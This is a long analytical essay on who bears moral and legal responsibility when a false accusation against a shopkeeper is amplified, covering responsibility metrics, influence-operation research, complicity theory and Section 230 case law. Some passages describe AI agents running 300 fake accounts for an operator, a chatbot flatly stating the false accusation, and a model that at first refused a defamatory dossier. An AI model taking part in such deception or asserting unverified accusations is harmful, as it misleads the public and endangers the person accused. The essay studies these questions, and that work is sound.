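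Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern dealt with this problem in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own action decided the outcome. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter scores 1, because k is zero. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided it, so each voter scores 1/6.

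One fake account is decisive only if exactly 99 others repost. The remaining 200 of the other 299 would have to stay silent, so k is 200 and the account's score is 1/201. The operator's score is 1 because none of the accounts would have reposted without his single order. Using more accounts would not lower his score. With 1,000, each account would score 1/901 and he would still score 1.

If 300 strangers had reposted the accusation independently, each would also score 1/201, but there would be no operator with a score of 1. The posts would look the same in both cases, so giving anyone a score of 1 requires evidence that one person controlled the accounts. This is one reason investigators put so much work into finding that evidence.

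Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be used to split a bill. The 300 accounts' scores add up to about 1.5 even without the operator's. The Shapley value does give shares, but the shares are wrong if the accounts are treated as 300 separate parties. In most of the orders in which the parties could join, at least 100 accounts have reposted before the recommender joins, so the recommender gets the credit for the jump in views. If the entire jump comes with the hundredth repost, the recommender's share rises from 98,500 views to about 131,000, and the accounts' combined share falls to about 68,000. The operator would seem less responsible merely because he had divided his work among many accounts, so it is better to count the people who made decisions.

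### From views to harm

The damage to the shopkeeper's reputation may have grown roughly in proportion to the number of views, but the loss of his windows and stock did not. Those losses came from a single attack, and whether an amplifier contributed to it depends on what it took to bring the group together. The next table is based on the rather crude assumption that the attack would happen as soon as the post passed a certain number of views.

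| Views needed for the attack | What would have been enough | Shapley shares (agents, recommender) | Degrees of responsibility (agents, recommender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The resident's post alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2,000 | Either amplifier | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| 4,000 | The agents, but not the recommender alone | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 100,000 | Only both together | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

The agents and the recommender contributed almost equally to the views, but the recommender's share of the attack can be half or nothing. If 4,000 views were enough to lead to the fire, the recommender's extra 195,000 did not contribute to it, though they did spread a lie about the shopkeeper to a far larger audience.

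Nobody would know the threshold in a real case, and the number of views is a poor guide to who saw the post. A recommender can show a post to people hundreds of miles away who will never pass the shop. The police could learn more by asking the attackers where they read the accusation than by studying the number of views.

Investigators of influence operations also find it difficult to measure effects on an audience. *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) notes that operators have an incentive to exaggerate their success, and that platforms tend to publish figures for reach or engagement, which don't directly measure an effect on the audience. One of Wanless's examples is Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative who claimed to have worked on presidential elections across Latin America and judged his success partly by how far his rumours spread. She argues that analysts need a baseline, a reason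 to connect the action to a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience.

That is hard to do while a campaign is still running. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who has since worked at Meta and OpenAI, devised a quicker method in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It places a campaign in one of six categories by how far it has spread beyond the community where it began.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
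|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without leaving the first community on each |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

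The scale helps investigators decide which operations need attention, and it corrects the habit of treating every network of fake accounts as a threat to democracy. But it has no baseline, so it can't show what the operator added. The day before the fire, the shopkeeper's case would have been in category 2, and the attack would arguably have moved it straight to category 6. It would have gone through the same categories if the resident's post had spread without the operator.

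### Whether exposure changes people

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether exposure changes attitudes. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added them for others. After a week, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

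The extension cut hostile posts by 91 per cent in one group and raised them by only 23 per cent in the other, yet the two groups' feelings changed by similar amounts. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to assume that doubling exposure doubles the harm.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment that tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between participants' feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence. The browser extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feed there, and the full effect might be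 larger.

Stray and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments with Meta, removing reshared posts or restoring a chronological feed didn't measurably change political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers substantially reduced what users saw from politically like-minded sources, which also reduced uncivil content, but polarization stayed about the same. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports similarly weak effects from slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site.

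Hostile posts may matter more than the general mix of sources. The Meta experiments changed the mix, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts. Even so, a shift of a couple of degrees on a hundred-point scale is far less serious than arson. A small average effect could mean that almost no one was affected, or that a few people were affected a great deal.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of a real influence operation, surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and checked which tweets could have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from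 politicians. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Most of those users were strong Republicans, who needed little persuasion to vote for Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian tweets and changes in attitudes or voting. This is good evidence against the idea that the tweets converted large numbers of voters. We can infer little from it about the Internet Research Agency's work on Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, and the study's sample may have been too small to detect a small effect.

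Some researchers think persuasion is the wrong thing to look for. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Zelenskyy's supposed luxuries, including one about Cartier jewellery. Before the stories appeared, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with words like "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could see how much conversation each story had created by counting posts on X that contained both. Each story accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of all talk about Zelenskyy in the following week.

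In this case, unusually, the baseline can almost be observed, because it was close to zero. But the measure tracks talk rather than belief, and someone who mocks the yacht story also uses the word "yacht". Linvill calls the 11 stories very well documented, so they may have been more successful than most. He argues that talk is enough for the operators' purposes, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what people think.

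The method would be much harder to use on authentic content. The resident's friends were discussing the shopkeeper before the agents reposted her words, so no distinctive word separates the operator's contribution from theirs.

AI has made campaigns cheaper, but in October 2026 DiResta still considered it an open question whether they work. Not everyone agrees that AI has made them better. In the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated. The report mainly documents greater speed and scale, and calls the output "AI slop".

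Greater volume might matter even if the quality stays the same. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site produced more articles after adopting AI, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the experiment gave readers the articles, whereas a site's operator first has to get people to look at them.

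The evidence for persuasion is stronger when people talk to an AI system. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates, and in which chatbots lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence. The chatbot in the shopkeeper's town falls somewhere between those conversations and a repost that someone scrolls past in a second. Its answer wasn't designed to persuade the man who asked about the rumour, but he was ready to believe it. If he then joined the attack, that one answer did more harm than most of the 200,000 views, and it doesn't appear in any of the platform's figures.

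## When is an amplifier morally responsible, and for how much?

The people who smashed the shopkeeper's windows and burned his stock are most to blame for the attack, since nobody forced them to do it. But they would not have gone to the shop without the accusation, and several parties had helped it reach them. Most philosophers would blame one of those parties only if it contributed to the attack, knew or should have known what it was contributing to, and had enough control to act otherwise.

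Responsibility can differ from one harm to another. For example, a party may be to blame for the damage to the shopkeeper's reputation but not for the fire.

### Contribution, knowledge and control

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident (originator) | Wrote the accusation | Believed it, but had seen the robber only at dusk | Could have gone to the police instead, or deleted the post later |
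| Operator | Had 300 fake accounts repost it | Knew the accounts were fake and did not check the accusation | Complete, until real users began to spread the post |
| Platform | Ran the recommender that showed it to strangers | Knew that bursts of fake activity can promote a post, but not about this post | Could adjust the ranking beforehand, or stop promoting the post after a report |
| Developer | Built the model behind the operator's agents | Knew that some people misuse such models, but had never heard of the operator | None after the download |
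| Ordinary reposter | Passed it on to some followers | Knew only what the post said | Could have scrolled past |

Nobody in the table knew that the accusation was false, so their responsibility depends largely on when ignorance is an excuse. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold people responsible for what they could and should have known, meaning what was possible to find out and worth the effort. The resident could not have identified the robber by thinking harder, but she could have considered how dark it was. Her mistake was sincere, but naming the shopkeeper in public was careless. The police could have checked where he had been. An ordinary reposter could hardly have investigated the robbery, though she would have lost nothing by leaving the post alone.

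Michael Zimmerman is more lenient about ignorance. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that all blame goes back to a wrong the person committed knowingly, which the reviewer notes would overturn many everyday judgements. On that view, a platform manager who never thought about fake accounts is blameless, while one who read a warning about them and set it aside is not. The disagreement matters less for large platforms than for individuals, because a company that has spent years deleting fake accounts can't claim it was unaware of the danger.

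The developer of the operator's model is harder to judge. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their theory, contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to later abuses but may not be to blame for them, whereas the consultants take part in the wrong itself. The developer resembles the researcher. It could do nothing once the operator had downloaded the model, so any blame must rest on earlier decisions, such as releasing the model without safeguards. That charge is weak if operators can easily switch the safeguards off, but a developer that knows this has to justify releasing the model at all.

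The operator meets all three conditions. He didn't know or care whether the accusation was true, and that doesn't excuse him, because he could have chosen not to amplify it. He would have done wrong even if the shopkeeper had been guilty, because he made one resident's opinion look like the opinion of 300 neighbours. He alone committed that deception, so he isn't an accomplice in it.

### Whether to blame the AI system

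The AI agents are a sixth candidate. Given only a vague goal, they might have picked the shopkeeper themselves, and the model behind them could probably have explained why naming a man might get him hurt. Such models sometimes refuse, as Claude did at first when the operators of the Malaysian campaign asked for a defamatory dossier. An employee who could understand the danger and refuse would share the blame for going ahead. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argues that AI systems could in principle meet the same conditions for responsibility as corporations.

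Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that a machine cannot suffer punishment. A developer can retrain a model, but that only changes how it behaves in future. It's also unclear what would bear the blame, because the 300 accounts may run on copies of one model that other people are using at the same moment for unrelated tasks.

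Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a compromise in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They allow that an artificial agent can be the source of a wrong, and that people may correct it or shut it down, without concluding that it deserves blame. This position fits the recommender, which only estimated how users would react. The case for blaming a language-model agent is stronger but unproven, because a system that can state good reasons for refusing may still not be the kind of thing that deserves resentment when it doesn't refuse.

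Blaming the agents would not make the operator less guilty, because recruiting a willing accomplice does not reduce a person's own guilt.

### The amplifier's defence

Amplifiers often say that they only passed something on. The argument is that they must be less to blame than the originator because they did not make the content and other people freely decided what to do about it.

Philosophers discuss such arguments under the heading of complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. Pardoning a wrong afterward may fall short of complicity, because the pardon did not help cause it.

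Lepora and Goodin judge an accomplice by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing to it, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The summary of their theory gives this formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

An accomplice is responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing and that the main act was wrong. If any of these conditions is entirely missing, the accomplice bears no responsibility or blame.

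Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the attack on the shop scores 0.8 for badness. The resident scores 0.9 for contribution and the operator 0.6, because there would have been no accusation without her. But she could barely have foreseen an attack, so her responsibility is 0.3, and she did not want one, so her score for shared purpose is 0. The operator knew he was stirring up a crowd against a named man, so his responsibility is 1, and his purpose partly overlapped with the attackers' purpose, say 0.5. Her blame is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22. His is (1 × 0.8 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.5), or 0.98.

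Nobody could measure these quantities, and the part of the formula for shared purpose oddly ignores how bad the wrong is, so the operator would still get 0.5 for it if the crowd had only left rude reviews. But the example shows why being the author does so little by itself to determine how responsible someone is. Authorship tends to increase a person's contribution, and often their knowledge, because the author may be the only one who saw what happened. Apart from such effects, it is hard to see why it should matter who wrote the words.

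The other half of the defence rests on the attackers' free choice. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers someone who pays a hitman. The hitman could have changed his mind, and this free choice makes him alone the killer and the client an accomplice. But the client still caused the murder and has to answer for that.

The operator did not hire anyone to attack the shop, so his link to the fire is weaker than the client's link to the murder. But the attackers' choice also came between the resident and the fire, so it can't make him less to blame than her. His own choice to repost her words came between her and the fire too. Lepora and Goodin give more weight to contributions later in the causal chain, and by that measure an amplifier's position is worse than the originator's.

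### Making no difference

An ordinary reposter may have a better excuse. The accusation had 200,000 views, and the attack would very likely have happened without her repost.

Christopher Kutz developed his theory of complicity partly for cases like this. His best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, which killed tens of thousands of people. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blogger's account of a discussion with him, 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crew took part. The same number of people would have died with 999 aircraft, so each crew member could say he had made no difference.

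Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, treats all of them as implicated. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle behind this judgement, which is that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz links each person to the wrong through what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each is carrying out a shared plan.

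Kutz's principle would cover anyone who knowingly joined the operator's campaign, even someone with only three followers. It doesn't cover most of the reposters, who didn't know about the campaign. The blogger raises a similar problem about drivers on the Washington Beltway, nearly all of whom go too fast. People die as a result, but no average driver makes the road more dangerous, and the drivers have no common project. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough. The expanded principle might cover a user who recognised that the accounts were fake and reposted the accusation anyway.

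Gardner thinks that an accomplice must make some causal contribution to the wrong. Encouragement that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only an attempt. But he rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. An arms dealer who says this may be right that just as many weapons would be sold without him, but he must still justify his own sales, and he doesn't make them to prevent other people's. On this view, a reposter whose post nobody saw did not contribute to the attack. If her cousin read it and joined the attackers, she did contribute, even if he would have seen the accusation elsewhere an hour later.

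Lepora and Goodin's account can also cover the reposter. They call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some situations but not others. A backup assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential contribution, because the first shot might have missed. Most reposts are also potentially essential, but with a much smaller chance of being needed. The reposter therefore bears a little blame for the attack if she should have seen the danger, and none if she could not have.

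Gardner's account suits the reposters better than Kutz's because the reposters had no shared plan. Kutz's account is more useful for people who work for an organisation. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. The engineer may have doubts about this, but takes part in it by staying in the job. Someone who tunes a recommender's weights is in a similar position if they have reason to believe those weights promote false accusations.

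Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can sincerely convince themselves that they only do technical work. She would ask whether that description is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. Someone whose job is to decide what people see cannot coherently describe it as only predicting clicks.

### When the amplifier is worse

In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Jim acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. An accomplice's blame therefore depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how much blame the person who commits it deserves. The same reasoning applies to a broadcaster that airs a false confession, knowing that interrogators forced it out of a prisoner. The broadcaster deserves a great deal of blame for amplifying the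 false claim, even though the prisoner who originated it may deserve none.

More often, the originator is sincere and the amplifier knows that the claim is false. If the operator had known that the shopkeeper spent that evening at his sister's house, the operator would have been spreading a lie, even though the resident wrote the same words in good faith. Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken argue that fake news can arise without an originator who means to deceive, and one of their examples is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory about child abuse at a Washington pizzeria. Tracing such a story to its source may reveal no liar there, and the first person who knew that it was false may have been an amplifier.

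Reaching a larger audience can also make an amplifier more blameworthy than the original speaker. A woman who warns a dozen friends about a man she distrusts has taken some care over who hears it. A celebrity who forwards the warning to two million strangers removes that limit, and probably knows more about how crowds of strangers behave. Both may be sincere, but the celebrity is more to blame if one of the strangers attacks the man.

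Originators are still worse in the most familiar case, in which one person invents a lie and others believe it and pass it on.

### What a share vouches for

How careful a reposter ought to be depends partly on what reposting means. In *How to Fix Fake News*, Regina Rini (2018) gives the example of a friend who passes on a scandalous rumour about a politician over drinks. The friend vouches for the rumour, even if she heard it from someone else, and her credibility suffers if it turns out to be false, which is part of why others can rely on her. This norm is much weaker on social media. When critics caught Donald Trump retweeting false statistics about race and crime, he replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me."

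Rini wants people to hold one another accountable online as they do in conversation, and suggests that platforms display how often each user shares disputed information. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that this would work only if we already knew which news was false. He also doubts that people are any better at stopping rumours at cocktail parties than online.

Marsili argues in *Retweeting* that a repost is not an endorsement. People usually read it as one, but users can reject that reading afterwards, or in advance with a line in their profile. A real endorsement can't be disowned this way, since nobody can sensibly say that they agree peas are legumes but don't believe it. Marsili classes a repost as an unusual kind of quotation, and notes that politicians exploit this deniability to escape criticism even when their original meaning was obvious.

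A quotation can still do harm. If Marsili is right, a reposter did not claim that the shopkeeper was a robber, but she did choose to show that claim to all her followers. She needs a reason for showing it to them, and the fact that she was only quoting does not give her one.

Record and Miller (2022), in *People, posts, and platforms*, argue that sharing has no stable norm. A single post reaches friends, colleagues and strangers who expect different things from it, and some posters take advantage of the confusion. In 2020 the Israeli journalist Shimon Riklin tweeted that a Jerusalem hotel had turned him away because he was not part of the protests against the prime minister. The hotel replied that its cameras showed he had never tried to enter, and Riklin then said the tweet was a joke.

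Record and Miller want platforms to add context to shared posts and to nudge users towards clearer norms. They also argue that what we can expect of people depends on what they can do in practice. If a platform is designed so that sharing a post takes one tap and checking it takes ten minutes, the platform is partly responsible for how rarely people check.

Rini's norm depends on speakers having a reputation to lose, and the operator's fake accounts had none. But they looked like 300 neighbours, each prepared to stand by the accusation. In an earlier paper, *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017), Rini argues that trusting people on one's own political side more than others isn't always a fault. If the same is true of neighbours, the operator exploited a reasonable habit, and the people he fooled are less to blame for reposting.

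A chatbot's flat statement that the shopkeeper robbed someone is closer to gossip over drinks than to a repost. The company offering the chatbot invites people to rely on such answers, so it can't treat them as mere quotations.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to examine what each official had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it, rather than simply blame the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, or blame everyone collectively, which hides the differences between them.

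A platform has the same problem. One engineer decided how much a repost should count, and another built the filter for fake accounts. A manager set a target for time spent on the site, and an executive kept the moderation team small. Perhaps none of these decisions would have led to the fire without the others. Thompson's approach can still distinguish between these people, because the executive may have seen warnings that never reached the engineers.

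Andreas Matthias identified a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after its maker has built it. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. The recommender might seem to be an example, since it learned from users' behaviour and no engineer programmed it to promote accusations against shopkeepers.

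Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design these machines and who will answer for them. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and argued that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied enough to cope with the new technology.

A platform seems to be responsible for harm its recommender amplifies even if nobody there could predict that a particular post would spread widely, because they could predict that operators would use fake accounts to promote some false accusations. Similarly, a bus company is responsible for the brakes on all its buses even though it doesn't know which ones will crash.

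Another reply is that people can fill the gap by taking on duties in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Thompson's related proposal for governments is to hold particular people accountable for an organisation's design before it fails. A company that runs AI agents could similarly name someone who must explain what the agents did and put it right.

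That person would owe the shopkeeper an explanation and a remedy even if they could not have prevented the harm, but they would not be to blame in the way the operator is. A company might also appoint somebody junior to take the punishment for decisions made higher up. The arrangement is fairer if the person has the power to change the system or switch it off.

A real gap in responsibility is most plausible when agents influence one another. Suppose several honest operators set their agents to share local news, and the agents' reactions to one another made the accusation popular. Each operator might have tested its own agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The experiment in which groups of agents developed preferences that no single agent had shown suggests this could happen. But now that researchers have published such results, operators have a reason to test their agents in groups,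 and ignorance will become a weaker excuse.

### A ladder for AI amplifiers

The conditions of blame are hard to apply without saying which facts would show that a party meets them. Healey's spectrum of state responsibility links degrees of state involvement to such evidence. This reference adapts it into the shorter ladder below, for people and companies that amplify content with AI. Neither Healey nor Smith and colleagues proposed this ladder, and nobody has tested it on real cases.

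| Step | The party's position | Facts that would place it there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Does not know that it is contributing, and reasonable checks would not have revealed it | No report or test result had warned it, and it had taken reasonable precautions | The developer, if it tested the model for such misuse before release |
| Negligent | Does not know, but should | Records of similar failures, and an affordable safeguard that it left out | The platform, if it knew that fake reposts misled its recommender and did not try to discount them |
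| Tolerating | Knows about the item or the campaign and could act, but does not | A dated, credible report that reached someone with the power to act, and logs of continued promotion | The platform, if the shopkeeper reported the post at noon and the recommender was still promoting it that night |
| Encouraging | Knowingly rewards or assists such amplification, while others choose the items | Payments, sales material or technical help | A dealer who sold the operator his accounts, knowing what they were for |
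| Directing | Chooses the item or the goal and orders its spread | Prompts, instructions or a contract | The operator |

A party's position can change within hours. The platform might be negligent in the morning and tolerating by the afternoon, once an employee has read the shopkeeper's complaint. A company that stops looking for fake accounts so that it won't find any is on the same step as one that finds them and does nothing. An operator who gives his agents a vague order, such as to make people angry about crime, is still directing them, because he chose a goal that would predictably require them to find a target for that anger.

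The lower steps also need some justification because they concern failures to act. Healey argues that even a state that helps stop a cyberattack coming from its territory bears some responsibility for the insecure systems that made the attack possible. Gardner holds that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, although it is usually more efficient for people to attend to their own conduct. Responsibility for failing to act depends largely on who is well placed to step in. In the shopkeeper's case, that was the platform, because only it could stop the recommender from promoting the post.

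The ladder shows how deeply a party was involved, but blame also depends on how bad the harm was and how much the party contributed to it. A platform that tolerates a campaign of death threats is more to blame than a teenager who directs three fake accounts to mock a teacher, even though the teenager is on the top step.

The most serious objection is that firms differ from states and that ranking a post doesn't amount to sponsoring it. A state has police and courts, and owes duties to other states under international law. A platform has to put every post somewhere in the order, including posts that its staff detest, so a high position doesn't express approval. If failing to stop a post counts as "tolerating" it, a platform tolerates nearly everything on its site and has good reason to remove any post that attracts a complaint, even if the post is true. The scale may fit companies even less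 well than it fits influence operations. Smith and colleagues note that it fits those less well than cyberattacks, because there are fewer international norms for blaming states and because some participants are unwitting or simply exercising free speech.

Much of this is right, and it limits how high a platform can be placed on the ladder. Ranking a post highly should not by itself put a platform above "negligent". A platform does not encourage a particular lie just because it earns money from engagement, since it earns money from photographs of the summer fair in the same way. A platform should count as "tolerating" a post only if it has received a complaint specific and credible enough that a reasonable employee would act on it.

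But the comparison with states counts against the platform in one respect. A democracy that wants to stop a rumour from spreading usually has to restrict what its citizens may say, whereas a platform can stop recommending a post without deleting it. After the shopkeeper complained, the platform could have stopped showing the accusation to strangers until somebody had checked it, and the resident's friends could still have read it on her page.

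## When are platforms liable for what their recommenders promote?

If the platform kept recommending the accusation after the shopkeeper complained, and he sued it for damages, he would probably lose in most of the United States, however clear his complaint was. In the European Union, his complaint could end the platform's legal protection for that post. A regulator there could also fine a large platform for running a recommender that fake accounts can easily exploit.

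### What Section 230 protects

American law traditionally distinguished between publishers and distributors. A newspaper that printed a defamatory letter was liable as if it had written the letter, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in the book. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, so a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

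The following year, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court held that this protection applied even after a company knew about harmful posts. An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and had listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked America Online to act. The court ruled for the company, partly because a service that became liable once it was notified would be tempted to delete anything that drew a complaint.

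The shopkeeper is in much the same position as Zeran. Whether the platform had read his complaint matters a great deal morally, but under *Zeran* it makes no difference to a defamation claim over the resident's words.

Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and copyright. A platform also loses its protection if it helped create the content or contributed materially to what made it unlawful. When Congress passed the law in 1996, few services chose posts for each user, and Congress did not say whether choosing them counts as publishing.

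### Publishing someone else's words or speaking for itself

Federal appeals courts disagree about what a platform does when it recommends a post. Some say it is publishing another person's post to more people, in which case Section 230 applies. Others say it is sending the user a message of its own, "you should see this".

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook, alleging that it had hosted Hamas's posts and that its algorithms had suggested them, along with potential friends, to people likely to be interested. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for Facebook. It reasoned that publishers have always arranged other people's material and decided who sees it, and that doing so with an effective algorithm is still publishing. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that when Facebook suggests a friend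 or a group, it sends its own message and helps build a network that might not otherwise exist.

The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). In 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston. The pastor, Clementa Pinckney, was one of the victims, and his daughter said Facebook's recommender had helped to radicalise Roof. The court compared ranking posts by engagement to a newspaper editor's choice of what to put on the front page. It also found that the complaint didn't plausibly connect Roof's use of Facebook with the murders. Judge Allison Rushing disagreed with part of the reasoning because she thought Section 230 did not cover Facebook's own suggestions of groups to join.

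*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) reached the opposite result. TikTok's recommender had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of a choking stunt. She died attempting it, and her mother sued. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that TikTok's selection of videos was the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. The girl had not searched for the videos, and the court left open whether Section 230 would apply if a user had.

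The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few weeks earlier. *Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide what a feed shows and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects them. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230.

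A feed can be both a platform's own speech and someone else's, which weakens that inference. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter, for example, exercises its own judgement and also publishes another person's words. Section 230 forbids courts to hold a platform liable as the publisher of other people's words, and choosing them is a large part of what publishers do. *Moody* also treated decisions to remove posts as expressive, so the Third Circuit's reasoning could be extended to ordinary moderation, which Congress passed Section 230 to protect. The inference is still appealing because platforms otherwise seem able to call the feed their own speech when a state tries to regulate it and someone else's when a victim sues.

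The better argument for the girl's mother is that TikTok, not the people who made the videos, chose to send them to a ten-year-old, using what it knew about her. A court could hold the company liable for that choice without deciding that everything a platform arranges is its own speech.

### The Rohingya case

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where many of the largest technology companies are based, faced the question again in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026). Two women from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sued for at least $150 billion on behalf of people whose villages had been attacked by soldiers and civilians.

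The plaintiffs said that Meta had arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook preinstalled, although it had too few moderators and users could not report posts in Burmese. They also objected to a ranking algorithm Facebook introduced in 2009. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated their theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more comments and shares, so Facebook shows it to more people. The attention rewards the user, who then writes more such stories and fewer recipes.

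On 28 April 2026 the court ruled for Meta. It held that matching users with posts is publishing, even when users have not asked for the posts, and that calling Facebook a defective product did not change this because the harm came from what people had written. It also held that Meta had not contributed materially to the posts, because the algorithm favoured whatever attracted engagement and nothing in the complaint plausibly suggested that it treated anti-Rohingya content differently.

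All three judges nevertheless thought the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, which bound them, had made Section 230 too broad. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publishing" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to print, withdraw or alter something. She compared a company that recommends content to a matchmaker or a recruiter and would have let the Rohingya case proceed.

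Nelson wanted to restore the distinction between publishers and distributors, which could make a platform liable for content it knew about. He also doubted that Section 230 should protect personalised recommenders, but thought the 2009 algorithm was too primitive to be a good test. Berzon replied that, according to the complaint, the algorithm had used people's interests to recommend content.

In *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, lawyers Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) compare the two opinions and conclude that Nelson would protect simple algorithms like this one. That goes a little further than his opinion, in which he mainly argued that the court should wait for a better case. He also thought the Rohingya plaintiffs' product claims would probably fail under California law even without Section 230, because Facebook may not be a "product".

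Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) treats such doubts as unnecessary in this case, describing the facts as a straightforward case for immunity despite the terrible tragedy.

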